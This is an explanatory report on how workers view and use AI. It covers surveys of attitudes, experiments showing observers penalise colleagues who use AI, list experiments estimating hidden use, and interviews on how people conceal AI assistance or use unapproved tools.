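On some questions, people who use AI more view it more favorably. Annenberg grouped its respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month, into 253 non-users, 583 light users (a few times at most) and 483 heavy users (many times or almost every day). The share who expected AI to be good for the United States over the next ten years was 9% among non-users, 14% among light users and 29% among heavy users. But an equal share of heavy users, 29%, expected it to be bad for the country.

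Expectations about jobs hardly varied with AI use: 58% of non-users, 59% of light users and 57% of heavy users expected a negative effect on employment. Views on privacy varied just as little, but 44% of heavy users expected AI to do good in education, compared with 14% of non-users. Heavy users seem to think better of what AI can do for a person, but they seem just as worried about its effect on the job market.

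Even where users are more positive, that doesn't show that using AI changed their minds. People who already liked AI may have been quicker to start using it. People who were disappointed may have stopped, and after a month they would count as non-users, which makes the remaining users look more enthusiastic even if nobody's opinion has changed. Income could also affect both chatbot use and attitudes toward AI. In Pew's February survey, 66% of upper-income adults used chatbots and 23% expected AI to be good for society, compared with 41% and 14% of lower-income adults. People with secure, well-paid desk jobs have more use for chatbots and perhaps less reason to fear them.

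Americans became more pessimistic about AI as more of them used it, which is some evidence against the idea that familiarity breeds approval. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Using AI might still improve people's opinion of it a little, while something stronger, such as news of layoffs, pushes opinion the other way. An employer could test whether use improves opinion by giving AI tools to a randomly chosen half of its staff and surveying everyone before and after.

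Gallup also infers cause from correlation when it calls manager support the strongest driver of adoption. Employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI use are 1.7 times as likely as others to use AI at least a few times a week, and 8.7 times as likely to strongly agree that AI has transformed how their organisation works. But managers may be more supportive where AI already works well. Some people also tend to choose "strongly agree" whatever the statement. That habit would inflate the second ratio but not the first, which is based on how often people use AI, and may partly explain why the second is so much larger.

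### Trust in employers

Pollsters have mostly asked about this indirectly. In a February Pew poll, 8% of people had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 59% had not too much or none, the same as in 2024. In the Quinnipiac poll, 76% said businesses were not open enough about how they use AI. In an Ipsos poll, 51% said AI at work would benefit only or mostly business owners and executives, and 6% said it would benefit only or mostly workers.

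All of these questions concern business in general, and people may judge their own employer more kindly, just as they are more hopeful about their own job. Gallup asked employees about their own organisations. In August, 26% said theirs had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI. Gallup stresses that three in four had not heard of one, but only 49% said their organisation had integrated AI at all, and some of the other employers may have nothing to plan. Even if everyone who had heard a clear plan worked for an organisation that had integrated AI, they would make up just 53% of the employees there, so close to half of those employees, at least, had not heard one.

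In February, 27% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI told Gallup that their workplace had changed in disruptive ways to a large or very large extent. Workers surveyed by the American nonprofit Jobs for the Future said that their employers trained and consulted them too little on AI (JFF, 2026). About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called protecting American workers an extremely or very important aim for AI policy.

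### Why workers welcome AI or keep away from it

The most common benefit people report is getting more done. In May, 65% of employees whose organisations had introduced AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity and efficiency. The comparable figure for developers and coding agents in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey was 69%. These are among the few survey questions that are nearly alike, although Gallup's figure may include people who don't use their employer's AI tools.

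Workshops with 54 Americans from seven industries, including law, education and journalism, help explain some of the mixed feelings behind these numbers. A team led by the Google researcher Allison Woodruff ran the workshops and published the results in 2024. Participants mostly expected AI to take over menial tasks, with people checking its work. They also thought it would worsen trends they already disliked in their industries, such as the loss of skills and human contact. The workshops took place before AI agents were common, so expectations may have changed since.

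Press accounts of individual workers are less systematic, but they cover a wider range of jobs. Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old store associate at the hardware chain Home Depot, uses an AI assistant at work. Jennifer Schalhoub, a freelance writer in New Jersey, lost her job writing letters to government officials and suspects that AI played a part. She told Reuters that AI was taking over because people cared less and less about the quality of the work, which would mean that workers can lose out to AI even when it does the job worse.

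Many workers who don't use AI told Gallup in February that they preferred to work without it, had ethical objections or worried about data privacy, Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Pew asked adults who never use chatbots, at work or elsewhere, to rate five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about personal information for 54%, distrust of their accuracy for 45% and not knowing how to use them for 29%.

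Only 3% of non-users called the fear that others would judge them a major reason for not using chatbots, and another 11% called it a minor one. This suggests that social pressure keeps few people away from chatbots altogether. It is much weaker evidence about workplaces, because many of these non-users are retired. People may also find it easier to say they are not interested than to admit they fear being judged.

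## Do people lose standing when colleagues know they used AI?

Few of the people who avoid chatbots told Pew that they feared being judged for using them. But in most experiments that test for this judgment, observers think less of a person once they learn that AI helped. The size of the drop varies widely, and some observers don't think less of the person at all.

The best-known tests come from Duke University. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

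### What people expect and what observers think

In the first experiment described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 497 people imagined finishing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Compared with the dashboard group, the AI group expected their managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to mention the tool.

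They were right about the direction. In the second experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a coworker, or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups. The 384 versions of the description varied the employee's age, gender and occupation, and participants rated AI users lower regardless of all three. Observers did not treat a 25-year-old differently from someone over 40, although Reif had thought they might.

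The comparison with a coworker's help is the most useful part of the design because it helps separate a penalty for using AI from a penalty for needing any help.

### Why help makes a person harder to read

Reif and colleagues explain their results with attribution theory, the psychology of how people explain one another's behaviour. People normally credit good work to the worker's ability or effort. Because AI reduces the ability and effort the work requires, observers can no longer tell how able the worker is or how hard they tried.

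Knowing that a programmer used AI can lower a reviewer's rating of them even without prejudice, because clean code becomes weaker evidence of skill. Suppose a reviewer believes that half of all programmers are strong, and that strong programmers working alone submit clean code 80% of the time and weak ones 40%. When he sees clean code from someone he doesn't know, the chance that its author is strong is 80 in 120, or 67%. If a coding agent raises the two figures to 90% and 80%, the chance falls to 90 in 170, or 53%. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports a similar effect for character, finding that people treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as less informative about the sender's morals.

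If ambiguity were the whole explanation, though, AI would protect the reputation of people whose work turned out badly. By the same arithmetic, a programmer who writes bad code alone has a 25% chance of being strong, while one who writes it with the agent has a 33% chance. And participants in the second experiment had only a description of the employee, so they were not discounting a good piece of work. They must also have drawn a conclusion from the decision to use AI. eWeek's *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers* describes this as a tendency to attribute AI use to "personal deficits" when the situation could explain it equally well. For example, someone may use a chatbot because a report is due soon, but observers suspect that they could not have written it themselves.

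Even this does not explain why help from a coworker damaged people's standing less, since asking a colleague should raise the same suspicion. Reif told Dolan that observers may be making assumptions about what AI users do with the time they save. That would explain the laziness ratings better than the competence ratings, but none of the four experiments tested it.

### Who gets the job

In the third experiment, the hiring task, the researchers first had 801 people do a visual task and report how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people, acting as managers, then chose between a candidate who used AI daily and one who never did. Managers who did not use AI hired AI users less often, and the more often managers used AI, the more likely they were to prefer the daily user.

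So an AI user's prospects depended on who was hiring, and a panel of AI enthusiasts would have penalised a candidate who didn't use it. Managers earned less if they passed over the better candidate, so it is less likely that they were simply expressing disapproval. But this doesn't mean they were prejudiced, since managers on each side may have sincerely believed that people like themselves would do better.

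The fourth experiment tested when the penalty disappears. Its 1,006 participants judged candidates for either a manual job, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI and others used traditional tools such as Microsoft Office. Participants who did not use AI thought the AI users were lazier, and therefore a worse fit, especially for the manual job. For the digital job, the penalty disappeared, and AI users were rated slightly better suited. Using AI regularly doesn't help with writing by hand, so some of the penalty for the manual job may be a sensible judgment about who has practised the relevant skill.

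### The same code, a less able author

Most of Reif's participants judged people in general office jobs. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, tested software engineers. They showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and said another engineer had written it, either with or without AI assistance. Reviewers who believed AI had helped rated the author's competence 9% lower.

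*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that the average rating fell from 6.80 for unassisted authors to 6.18 for AI-assisted ones on an 11-point scale. The 0.62-point drop is 9% of the original rating, but only about 6% of the length of the scale. The effect size was *d* = −0.31, meaning that the average fell by 0.31 times the typical spread of individual ratings. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an unassisted author would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI-assisted one about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A penalty of this size would be hard to notice in a single review, although it is easy to detect across a thousand reviewers.

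Because the code was the same, reviewers' lower rating of the engineer with AI cannot be explained by AI-assisted code being worse, or by weaker engineers or those with duller tasks using AI more. Reviewers rated the quality of the work at 7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The reviewers may have been rational. They were asked how competent the author was, and Henrik's arithmetic applies to them too. Code that an assistant partly wrote is weaker evidence of its author's skill. The reviewers seem to have reasoned this way, because they credited authors who had used AI with well under half of the contribution. The experiment can't show whether their beliefs about AI use are fair.

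Reviewers who had not adopted the company's coding assistant rated the author's competence 0.90 points lower for using AI, while those who had adopted it barely lowered their ratings. The penalty was larger when the author was a woman or an older engineer.

In another part of the research, 919 engineers at the same company rated, on a seven-point scale, their agreement that their manager would think less of their coding ability if the manager knew they used AI. The average was below two for both men and women, so most engineers expected little or no harm. Among those who did expect harm, scoring above four, 33% had adopted the AI assistant, compared with 61% of those who expected a minimal penalty. The fear may have kept them from using the tool, but engineers who had never tried it may also have been more pessimistic about how managers regarded it.

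### Paying AI users less

Lower competence ratings matter more if they also lead to lower pay. In *The AI Penalization Effect*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) ran 11 studies with 3,846 participants and found that people consistently paid less to workers who used AI. In the first study, 303 participants imagined running a small business that had paid graphic designers $40 to $60 for about an hour's work. A new designer agreed to make an advertisement and estimated that it would take an hour. Half of the participants also read that the designer had asked to use an AI system and that they had allowed it. These participants offered $33 on average, less than the $40 minimum they had supposedly paid before, while the others offered $47.

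| Imagined payment | Without AI | With AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for a new designer (303 people) | $47 | $33 | 30% |
| Bonus for a freelancer | $27 | $15 | 44% |
| Bonus for a salaried designer | $31 | $16 | 48% |
| Fee for a designer with no shared history | $48 | $36 | 25% |
| Fee after four years of working together | $53 | $40 | 25% |

The effect in the first study was *d* = −1.23, about four times the size of the competence penalty in the code experiment. The researchers attribute the lower pay to participants' belief that AI-assisted workers deserved less credit for the result. The link between credit and pay weakened when cutting pay was less acceptable, for instance because of a contract. Freelancers and others without firm contracts are therefore most at risk of lower pay.

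The pay reduction persisted in the last two studies, which used real gig workers and real payments. This answers the most serious doubt about the series, that people may cut hypothetical pay more readily than real pay. A smaller doubt is that in the first study only the designer with AI made a request, which participants may have treated as an opening to negotiate. Paying someone less is also not quite the same as thinking less of them, since a client may consider the designer perfectly able and still feel that the software did part of the work.

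### Paying to punish them

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Paweł Niszczota and Cassandra Grützner tested whether people would spend their own money to reduce the earnings of someone who had used AI. They first recruited people to count particular emojis in five crowded grids, each worth 20p. Most of these people could press a button to see a correct answer from an AI model. Then 491 people from a broadly representative British sample received 40p each and learned how many times a counter had pressed the button. They could give up some of their money to reduce the counter's earnings by five pence for every penny, with no financial gain to themselves.

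Counters who had used AI for all five grids lost 36% of their bonus on average. Losses rose steadily with use, from 14% for one grid to 30% for four. Counters with no access to AI still lost about 10%, so some people destroyed a stranger's money for no evident reason.

The abstract describes the 36% as a share of earnings, but it is a share of the £1 bonus. The counters also had a guaranteed £1 fee that punishers couldn't reduce, so the average loss was about 18% of the total they were due, or 36p out of £2. The average punisher spent about 7p to impose this loss. The median loss was 20% of the bonus, so a minority of severe punishers pulled the average up.

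The task probably exaggerates whatever resentment exists at work. An emoji counter who presses the AI button contributes nothing and collects the full reward, while a developer using a coding agent still has to frame the problem, check the result and answer for it. Participants may have been punishing unearned pay rather than AI use itself. A comparison in which counters could copy the answers from a printed sheet would have helped separate the two. Participants also judged 13 cases that differed mainly in AI use, so they could easily tell what the experiment was about, although the results held in the first block of decisions alone. People who regularly used AI themselves increased their punishment less as the counters used it more.

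### "10x lazier"

The Atlassian experiment comes closer to an ordinary career decision. It found a 24-point drop in recommendations for a prominent project when an email's writer admitted using AI. Atlassian varied the wording of the admission. When the writer said that AI "saved me time", 43% would recommend them, and when the writer said it supported the team and the client, 51% would. Both figures were well below the result for writers who didn't mention AI. If the other wordings got similar results, roughly 70% of the comparison group would have recommended the writer, and mentioning AI reduced the writer's supporters by about a third.

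Atlassian's most quotable finding is that participants rated the AI user as "10x lazier". Its account of the method does not explain the scale behind this number. A tenfold difference is hard to get from an ordinary rating, because on a scale from one to seven the highest possible average is only seven times the lowest. The number more likely comes from a ratio of percentages, such as the share of participants who called the writer lazy. If 2% did so without the note and 20% with it, the writer would be "ten times lazier", although four in five participants still would not have called the writer lazy. Ratios built on such small shares are also unstable. In a comparison group of 200, 2% is four people, and if two more had called the writer lazy, the ratio would have fallen from ten to less than seven. The 24 points are a safer guide to the size of the penalty.

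The comparison is a little unfair to AI because one group read a note in which a colleague volunteered how the work got done, and the other group read no such remark. Saying that work took little time may sound lazy whatever the tool. A note about reusing last year's template would have tested this.

Atlassian sells workplace software, so it has an interest in these results. Another article from the same research team, *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* (Sands, 2026), appeared beneath a banner for one of the company's own AI products. The article reports that reviewers were 22% less likely to catch flaws in drafts that AI had polished. That finding is unlikely to help sell AI products, and it gives colleagues a good reason to be wary of an AI-assisted email that reads well.

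### Where the penalty shrinks

Software engineers may lose less standing than other people for using AI. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six preregistered studies by Scott Claessens and colleagues, which asked 3,935 British participants how they regarded people who gave tasks to AI. Participants were far less critical of using AI for computer code and daily schedules than for apologies, love letters and wedding vows. Someone who used AI for a personal message seemed less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even if they finished the message themselves, gave good reasons and were honest about using AI.

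The difference makes sense if people care about effort for different reasons in different tasks. People expect an apology to take effort, but few care how hard a sorting function was to write. The British public was also mostly judging character, whereas the engineers in the code experiment were judging skill at their own trade, where relying on help can look like a weakness. A developer might therefore escape the moral criticism and still lose some professional respect. *Social Judgments of Generative AI Users*, a review of this research, separates judgments of competence from judgments of warmth for much the same reason. Moral criticism isn't limited to intimate tasks, however. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports four studies in three countries, with 1,219 participants, in which people who completed a task with AI received lower ratings for moral character. The researchers link the lower ratings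 to how much effort observers think those people made.

The clearest exception to the penalty is the Microsoft experiment, in which engineers did not mark down AI-assisted authors. Butler and colleagues estimated the effect on perceived competence at −0.034 in standardised units, with a 95% range from −0.130 to +0.061. The penalty in the Chinese experiment would be about −0.28 on the same scale. The Microsoft result rules out a penalty that large, but not one a little under half that size. For comparison, having a junior rather than a very senior job title lowered the author's rating by 0.178.

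Butler and colleagues suggest that AI use has become too common at Microsoft for colleagues to infer much from it. Of the engineers who took part, 97.8% used AI to generate code, whereas only 41% at the Chinese company had ever tried its assistant. Arithmetic supports the idea. Suppose that half of all engineers are strong, and that 30% of the strong ones and 60% of the weak ones use AI. An engineer who uses AI then has a one in three chance of being strong. If 97% of strong engineers and 99% of weak ones use it, the chance is 49.5%, almost the same as the 50% chance for any engineer.

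Some evidence suggests that the penalty will not fade as AI spreads, although it should if this is right. Butler and colleagues cite thirteen experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who found that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI, even if the AI only proofread the work. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology, but it remained, and Schilke and Reimann expected it to persist as AI spread. Atlassian's results also suggest that the penalty persists. In its survey, 94% of American office workers said they used AI, yet its separate experiment found one of the larger penalties.

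Several differences between the Microsoft and Atlassian studies could explain why their results disagree. The Microsoft study involved engineers and code, while the Atlassian study involved office workers and an email. At Microsoft, every piece of code carried a sentence saying whether the author had used AI, so mentioning AI could not stand out as it did in Atlassian's note. Engineers may also have skipped over the sentence. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of AI use being normal. An experiment that ran both designs in the same company would be more informative than another survey of how common AI has become.

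### Strangers and colleagues

Reif told Dolan that the people in these experiments were judging strangers, so the penalty might be weaker between people who already know each other. She could not say what happens when someone with a long reputation for hard work starts using AI.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect among colleagues who know each other. A participant who knows only two facts about a person will rely heavily on both, and Butler and colleagues explain the junior penalty the same way, since their reviewers had little more than a job title to go on. Henrik has read Dorota's code for years, so learning that she used AI should change his opinion of her less than it would change a stranger's, unless he starts to wonder how much of her earlier code she wrote herself.

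The only direct test in these experiments weakly suggests that a longer working relationship doesn't reduce the penalty for using AI. Kim and colleagues asked some participants to imagine that they had worked with the designer for four years. These participants offered the designer more money overall, but the reduction for using AI was $13, compared with $12 for a newcomer. With 200 participants split into four groups, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few dollars, and an imagined history is a poor substitute for a real one.

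A colleague's AI use may change how coworkers behave as well as how they rate that colleague. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* reports that coworkers give less help to a colleague they see as dependent on AI, particularly in competitive workplaces. *Inspired or entitled?* finds that when people rely on one another's work, those who see a colleague do well with AI tend to ask that colleague for advice and then perform better. When people work separately, those who see a colleague do well with AI tend to feel entitled and perform worse.

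However, strangers make some of the decisions that matter most to a career. Recruiters read applications from people they don't know, clients choose freelancers from a profile, and a promotion committee may include managers who know a candidate only from a file. Patients often choose doctors this way too. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people read fictitious advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The vignette experiments are a fair model of decisions like these, but a much poorer model of how colleagues who know each other judge one another.

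## Do people hide their AI use?

If colleagues think less of people who use AI, those people have a reason to hide it, and surveys that ask them directly may undercount users. Anonymity doesn't fully solve this, because people also like to look good to themselves. Researchers have tried asking people about their peers, and asking questions whose numerical answers don't reveal whether the respondent uses AI.

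### Asking about other people

In the winter of 2024–25, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas anonymously surveyed 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own and their peers' AI use. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% said they used AI, but 90% believed that the average student did. The most common answer for students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for their peers' use was four to five, Imas said in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025).

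The method relies on people being more honest about their friends' AI use than about their own. The University of Chicago explains that every student is somebody's peer, so honest and well-informed answers to the two questions should agree. Imas thinks the true share of users is close to 90%.

That is probably too strong. Suppose exactly 60% of students use AI and everyone knows it. When asked whether the average student uses AI, all of them could say yes, because most students do. The survey would then show 60% for students' own use and 100% for the average student's, without anybody lying. The question about days per week is less prone to this problem, and the gap there is also wide.

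Students may also overestimate their peers' use, as American students in the 1980s overestimated how much their peers drank. Chatbots are easy to see on other people's laptops, and students who don't use them attract no attention. The researchers asked another 98 undergraduates to explain the gap, and most cited shame or fear of seeming unable to do the work. This is evidence that students attach a stigma to AI, but it can't show how many of the original 338 lied, because the 98 were guessing about other people's motives.

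Imas said the gap could reverse where employers encourage AI, so its direction is a clue to which answer people think is respectable.

### Hiding the answer in a count

In a list experiment, people report only how many statements on a list are true of them. Suppose a company wants to know how many employees have used AI on a task without telling their manager. It randomly splits 500 employees into two equal groups. Each person in the first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I changed teams last year", and reports how many are true, from zero to four. The second group does the same with a fifth statement added, "I have used AI on a task without telling my manager".

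The first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.3. Because the company split people at random, the harmless statements should contribute about 1.9 in both groups, so the other 0.4 must come from the added statement. That statement adds one only for each person who did it, so an estimated 40% did it. If Dorota answers "three", nobody can tell which three statements she meant.

The estimate is wrong if people miscount, or if the fifth statement changes how they treat the other four. Answering "five" also reveals that the fifth statement is true of that person, so researchers mix common statements with rare ones so that few people have to give that answer.

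This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If individual counts typically vary by about one around the average, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(1/250 + 1/250), or about 18 percentage points, so the interval around the company's 40% runs from 22% to 58%. Asking all 500 people directly would give a margin of about four points, but the resulting figure might be too low.

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran a list experiment with 1,386 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. The estimated share who had cheated with ChatGPT was almost three times the share who admitted it when asked directly. The students had good reason to lie, since their university could expel repeat offenders.

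A list experiment found much less hiding among paid participants in online research. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, a website that recruits such participants. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

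The researchers also checked actual use by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, to records of the studies they had completed. Of these workers, 68% had used it on at least one study. In a follow-up, 63% of the surveyed workers said they used ChatGPT weekly. If the 408 were typical of such users, at least 43% of those surveyed (0.63 × 0.68) had used it on a study, three times the list estimate.

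The 408 workers were probably not typical, since the researchers had selected established users and experienced workers. They averaged about 1,700 studies each, and a single exchange with ChatGPT counted as use. Only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their studies. Some surveyed workers may have forgotten an isolated case or not thought of it as help. Using a list can spare people embarrassment, but it doesn't help them remember.

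Indirect methods can also confuse people or make a topic seem more sensitive than it did before, according to *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on social desirability bias. For example, an employee who has to do arithmetic before answering a question about chatbots may suspect that using them is shameful.

### When workers can't hide it

David Almog of the Kellogg School of Management tested what people do when someone who matters to their career can see how much they rely on AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, he hired 450 American freelancers in July 2025 through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. Each sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. After choosing an answer, they saw a recommendation from an AI that they knew was right 85% of the time. If it differed from their answer, they could switch to it or keep their own.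 The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get a second job at double the pay. Scores from a human resources specialist would guide who was chosen.

For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew which group they were in. They also knew that Almog had told the specialist to score people only on how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI, so relying on the AI should not have counted against them.

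| | AI reliance private | AI reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer (all images) | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer (when it disagreed) | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance on AI was visible switched to its answer 14% less often and gave about 1.4 more wrong answers per 50 images. They spent two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were not measurably better. The workers were also no better at rejecting bad advice. When Almog cancelled 14% of the private group's switches at random in a simulation, accuracy fell by almost the same amount as it had for the visible group.

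In his model, this could be a sensible response. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their own, *p*, is below the chance that the AI is right, *κ*. If the evaluator marks people down for relying on AI, the cut-off falls to *κ* − *λ*, where *λ* is the penalty for one more switch, measured in correct answers. When returning workers later scored one another, each percentage point of accuracy added one point to a profile's score and each percentage point of AI reliance subtracted 0.36, so *λ* is 0.36. With *κ* at 0.85, the cut-off is 0.49. A worker who expected such an evaluator would do best to keep an answer they were 60% sure of, even though the AI was more likely to be right.

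Half of the workers whose reliance on AI was visible also read, as reassurance, that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork, but they cut back just as much as the other half. Some said this had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

Almog also tried to find out what the workers feared. He let them choose one quality to highlight in public feedback that future employers would see. When the feedback would also show whether they had used more AI than average, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement rose from 11.9% to 25.8%, though effort was still the most popular choice.

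The experiment is strong evidence that visibility alone can reduce reliance on AI, because Almog assigned visibility at random in a real job with pay at stake. It is weaker evidence about how large the effect is in an office, because the AI labelled pictures and did not generate anything, the job lasted about half an hour, and the evaluator knew only two numbers about each person.

### How workers cover their tracks

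People who draft text or code with a chatbot can often avoid the choice Almog's workers faced by using AI and removing the signs of it. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 people about this between December 2024 and January 2025. They worked in fields including software, law, marketing and academic research, and all used generative AI at least weekly.

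Interviewees knew which signs reveal AI use. A software engineer said that ChatGPT adds many more comments to code than developers normally do. A lecturer used his university's guidelines for spotting AI in students' essays to avoid words such as "delves" and "underscores" in his own writing.

The researchers distinguish two motives for removing signs of AI use. They call it concealment when a person fears being judged, and critique when the output isn't good enough. The same edit can serve both purposes. Some interviewees took professional pride in leaving no trace, because only someone who knew the job well could fix what the AI had got wrong. So the absence of these signs doesn't prove that a writer was ashamed of using AI.

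People hid their AI use mainly from those who might think less of them for it. A trainee solicitor avoided the subject with older colleagues, who she thought looked down on AI. A social media manager used a chatbot to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and let her believe he had done it himself. "She thought I was a genius," he said. He hid it more to get the credit than to avoid disapproval.

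Unclear company policy made people more cautious. A cybersecurity engineer said she wouldn't want to tell colleagues about her daily use while her employer's rules were still in draft, and she suspected that everybody used AI and nobody mentioned it. Without settled rules, employees don't know whether admitting to AI use will bring mild disapproval or a reprimand, so even someone who doesn't mind disapproval has reason to wait. Their silence leaves newcomers with no examples of acceptable use, which may make AI seem more disreputable than it is.

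Concealment also makes it harder for colleagues to learn from one another. At a weekly meeting where people described how they used AI, a software architect learned that Copilot could write unit tests, which are small automatic checks on code. He hadn't thought of trying it. The colleague with the broken spreadsheet learned only whom to ask next time. A junior data analyst assumed that only people at his level used AI, and was surprised that his boss did too. Xia and colleagues argue that when staff keep their AI use private, organisations cannot tell what works and may miss errors.

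People who don't mention their AI use aren't always hiding it. The software engineer who had noticed ChatGPT's extra comments also said that nobody cared how the work got done, and a professor compared talking about AI to talking about Excel. The sample is small and nearly two years old, and the researchers excluded people whose employers banned AI, who have the most reason to hide their use.

### Disapproving colleagues and unapproved tools

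Dorota hides her coding agent from Henrik because of what he would think of her, not because her employer forbids it. If she pasted the company's code into a chatbot on her private account, she might hide that too, but for fear of being disciplined. Security specialists call this second kind of use shadow AI, because the organisation has not approved the tool.

Companies have practical reasons to forbid AI use. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that staff had uploaded confidential source code to a public chatbot, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). The paper also cites a 2025 IBM study in which one organisation in five had suffered a breach due to unapproved AI use ("shadow AI"), while only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect such use. Engineering Enablement's *AI Impact Report* (2026), which draws on data from more than 400 companies, warns that developers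 are bypassing their employers' controls.

A ban can hurt people who depend on the tools. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals, who found that generative AI made them more productive and less reliant on sighted colleagues. Some couldn't use it because of their organisations' policies. Their approved alternative may be to ask a colleague for help, which can mean revealing a disability.

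The two kinds of hiding call for different responses. An employer can reduce shadow AI by approving a good tool and writing clear rules, but neither will change Henrik's opinion. Surveys often don't separate the two. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide in which 61% had avoided revealing their AI use at work and 44% had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. If both percentages describe the same group, at least 17% hid their use without having broken a policy. The share who hid it because of their colleagues could be much larger, since some of the rule-breakers may have had that worry too.

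### How most people can be both open and secretive

Atlassian reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In its survey of 1,006 American knowledge workers in April and May 2026, about three in four said they were open about their AI use with their manager and peers, though the same article also gives the figure as "nearly 80%". The table compares this with three estimates of concealment, two cited in *Detecting Shadow AI* and one from *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), an online survey of 180 chatbot users.

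| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | Reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks | 52% of people who used AI at work |
| *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, 2024 | Had used a chatbot secretly | 62% of 180 users |
| Global study, 2025 | Had avoided revealing their use of AI at work | 61% |
| Atlassian, 2026 | Open about their AI use with manager and peers | About 75% |

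Atlassian measured whether people are generally open about their AI use, while the global study measured whether they had ever hidden it. Someone who usually talks freely about AI but once kept quiet about a chatbot-written report would count as open in the first and secretive in the second. If 75% of a single group were generally open and 61% had hidden their use at some point, at least 36% would have done both. Dorota, who tells her director about the agent but leaves it out of what she sends Henrik, could truthfully report both.

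The Microsoft figure measures reluctance to admit AI use, and a reluctant person may still admit it. Xia and colleagues overlook this distinction when they cite the same study as showing that 53% of employees do not disclose their AI use to their employers.

When and where people were surveyed probably matters too. The concealment figures are older, and Atlassian, unlike the global study, surveyed only Americans. People may have become more open about using AI as it became ordinary. Butler and colleagues found that in late 2025, Microsoft engineers rated their comfort with disclosing AI use at 6.17 out of seven for writing code and 5.97 for reviewing it. Their wish for others to know was somewhat weaker than their comfort with disclosure, so some may not mention their AI use unless asked.

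Atlassian's figure has the same weakness as any answer to a direct question, because people also like to claim they are honest. Its own experiment found that people who mentioned AI fared worse than those who didn't, so it would be odd for three in four workers to take that risk. Perhaps many of them work in places where AI carries no stigma, or don't know that mentioning it can hurt them. Some may be describing how they would like to behave.

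### What people put in writing

Scientists rarely disclose AI use, even when the rules require it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that 70% of the journals studied had AI policies, most of which required disclosure, but only 76 of 75,000 papers published since 2023 (0.1%) mentioned using AI. Many of those papers presumably had no AI use to disclose, so the rate among papers suspected of using AI is more useful. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) puts it at about one in 40. Authors may fear stigma, or they may not think that using AI to polish their English counts.

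Some open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, also have rules on disclosing AI use. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 137 of the AI policies it studied in popular projects, or 48.8%, require contributors to disclose it. The Linux kernel has stopped requiring contributors to name the model, to avoid giving software companies free advertising.

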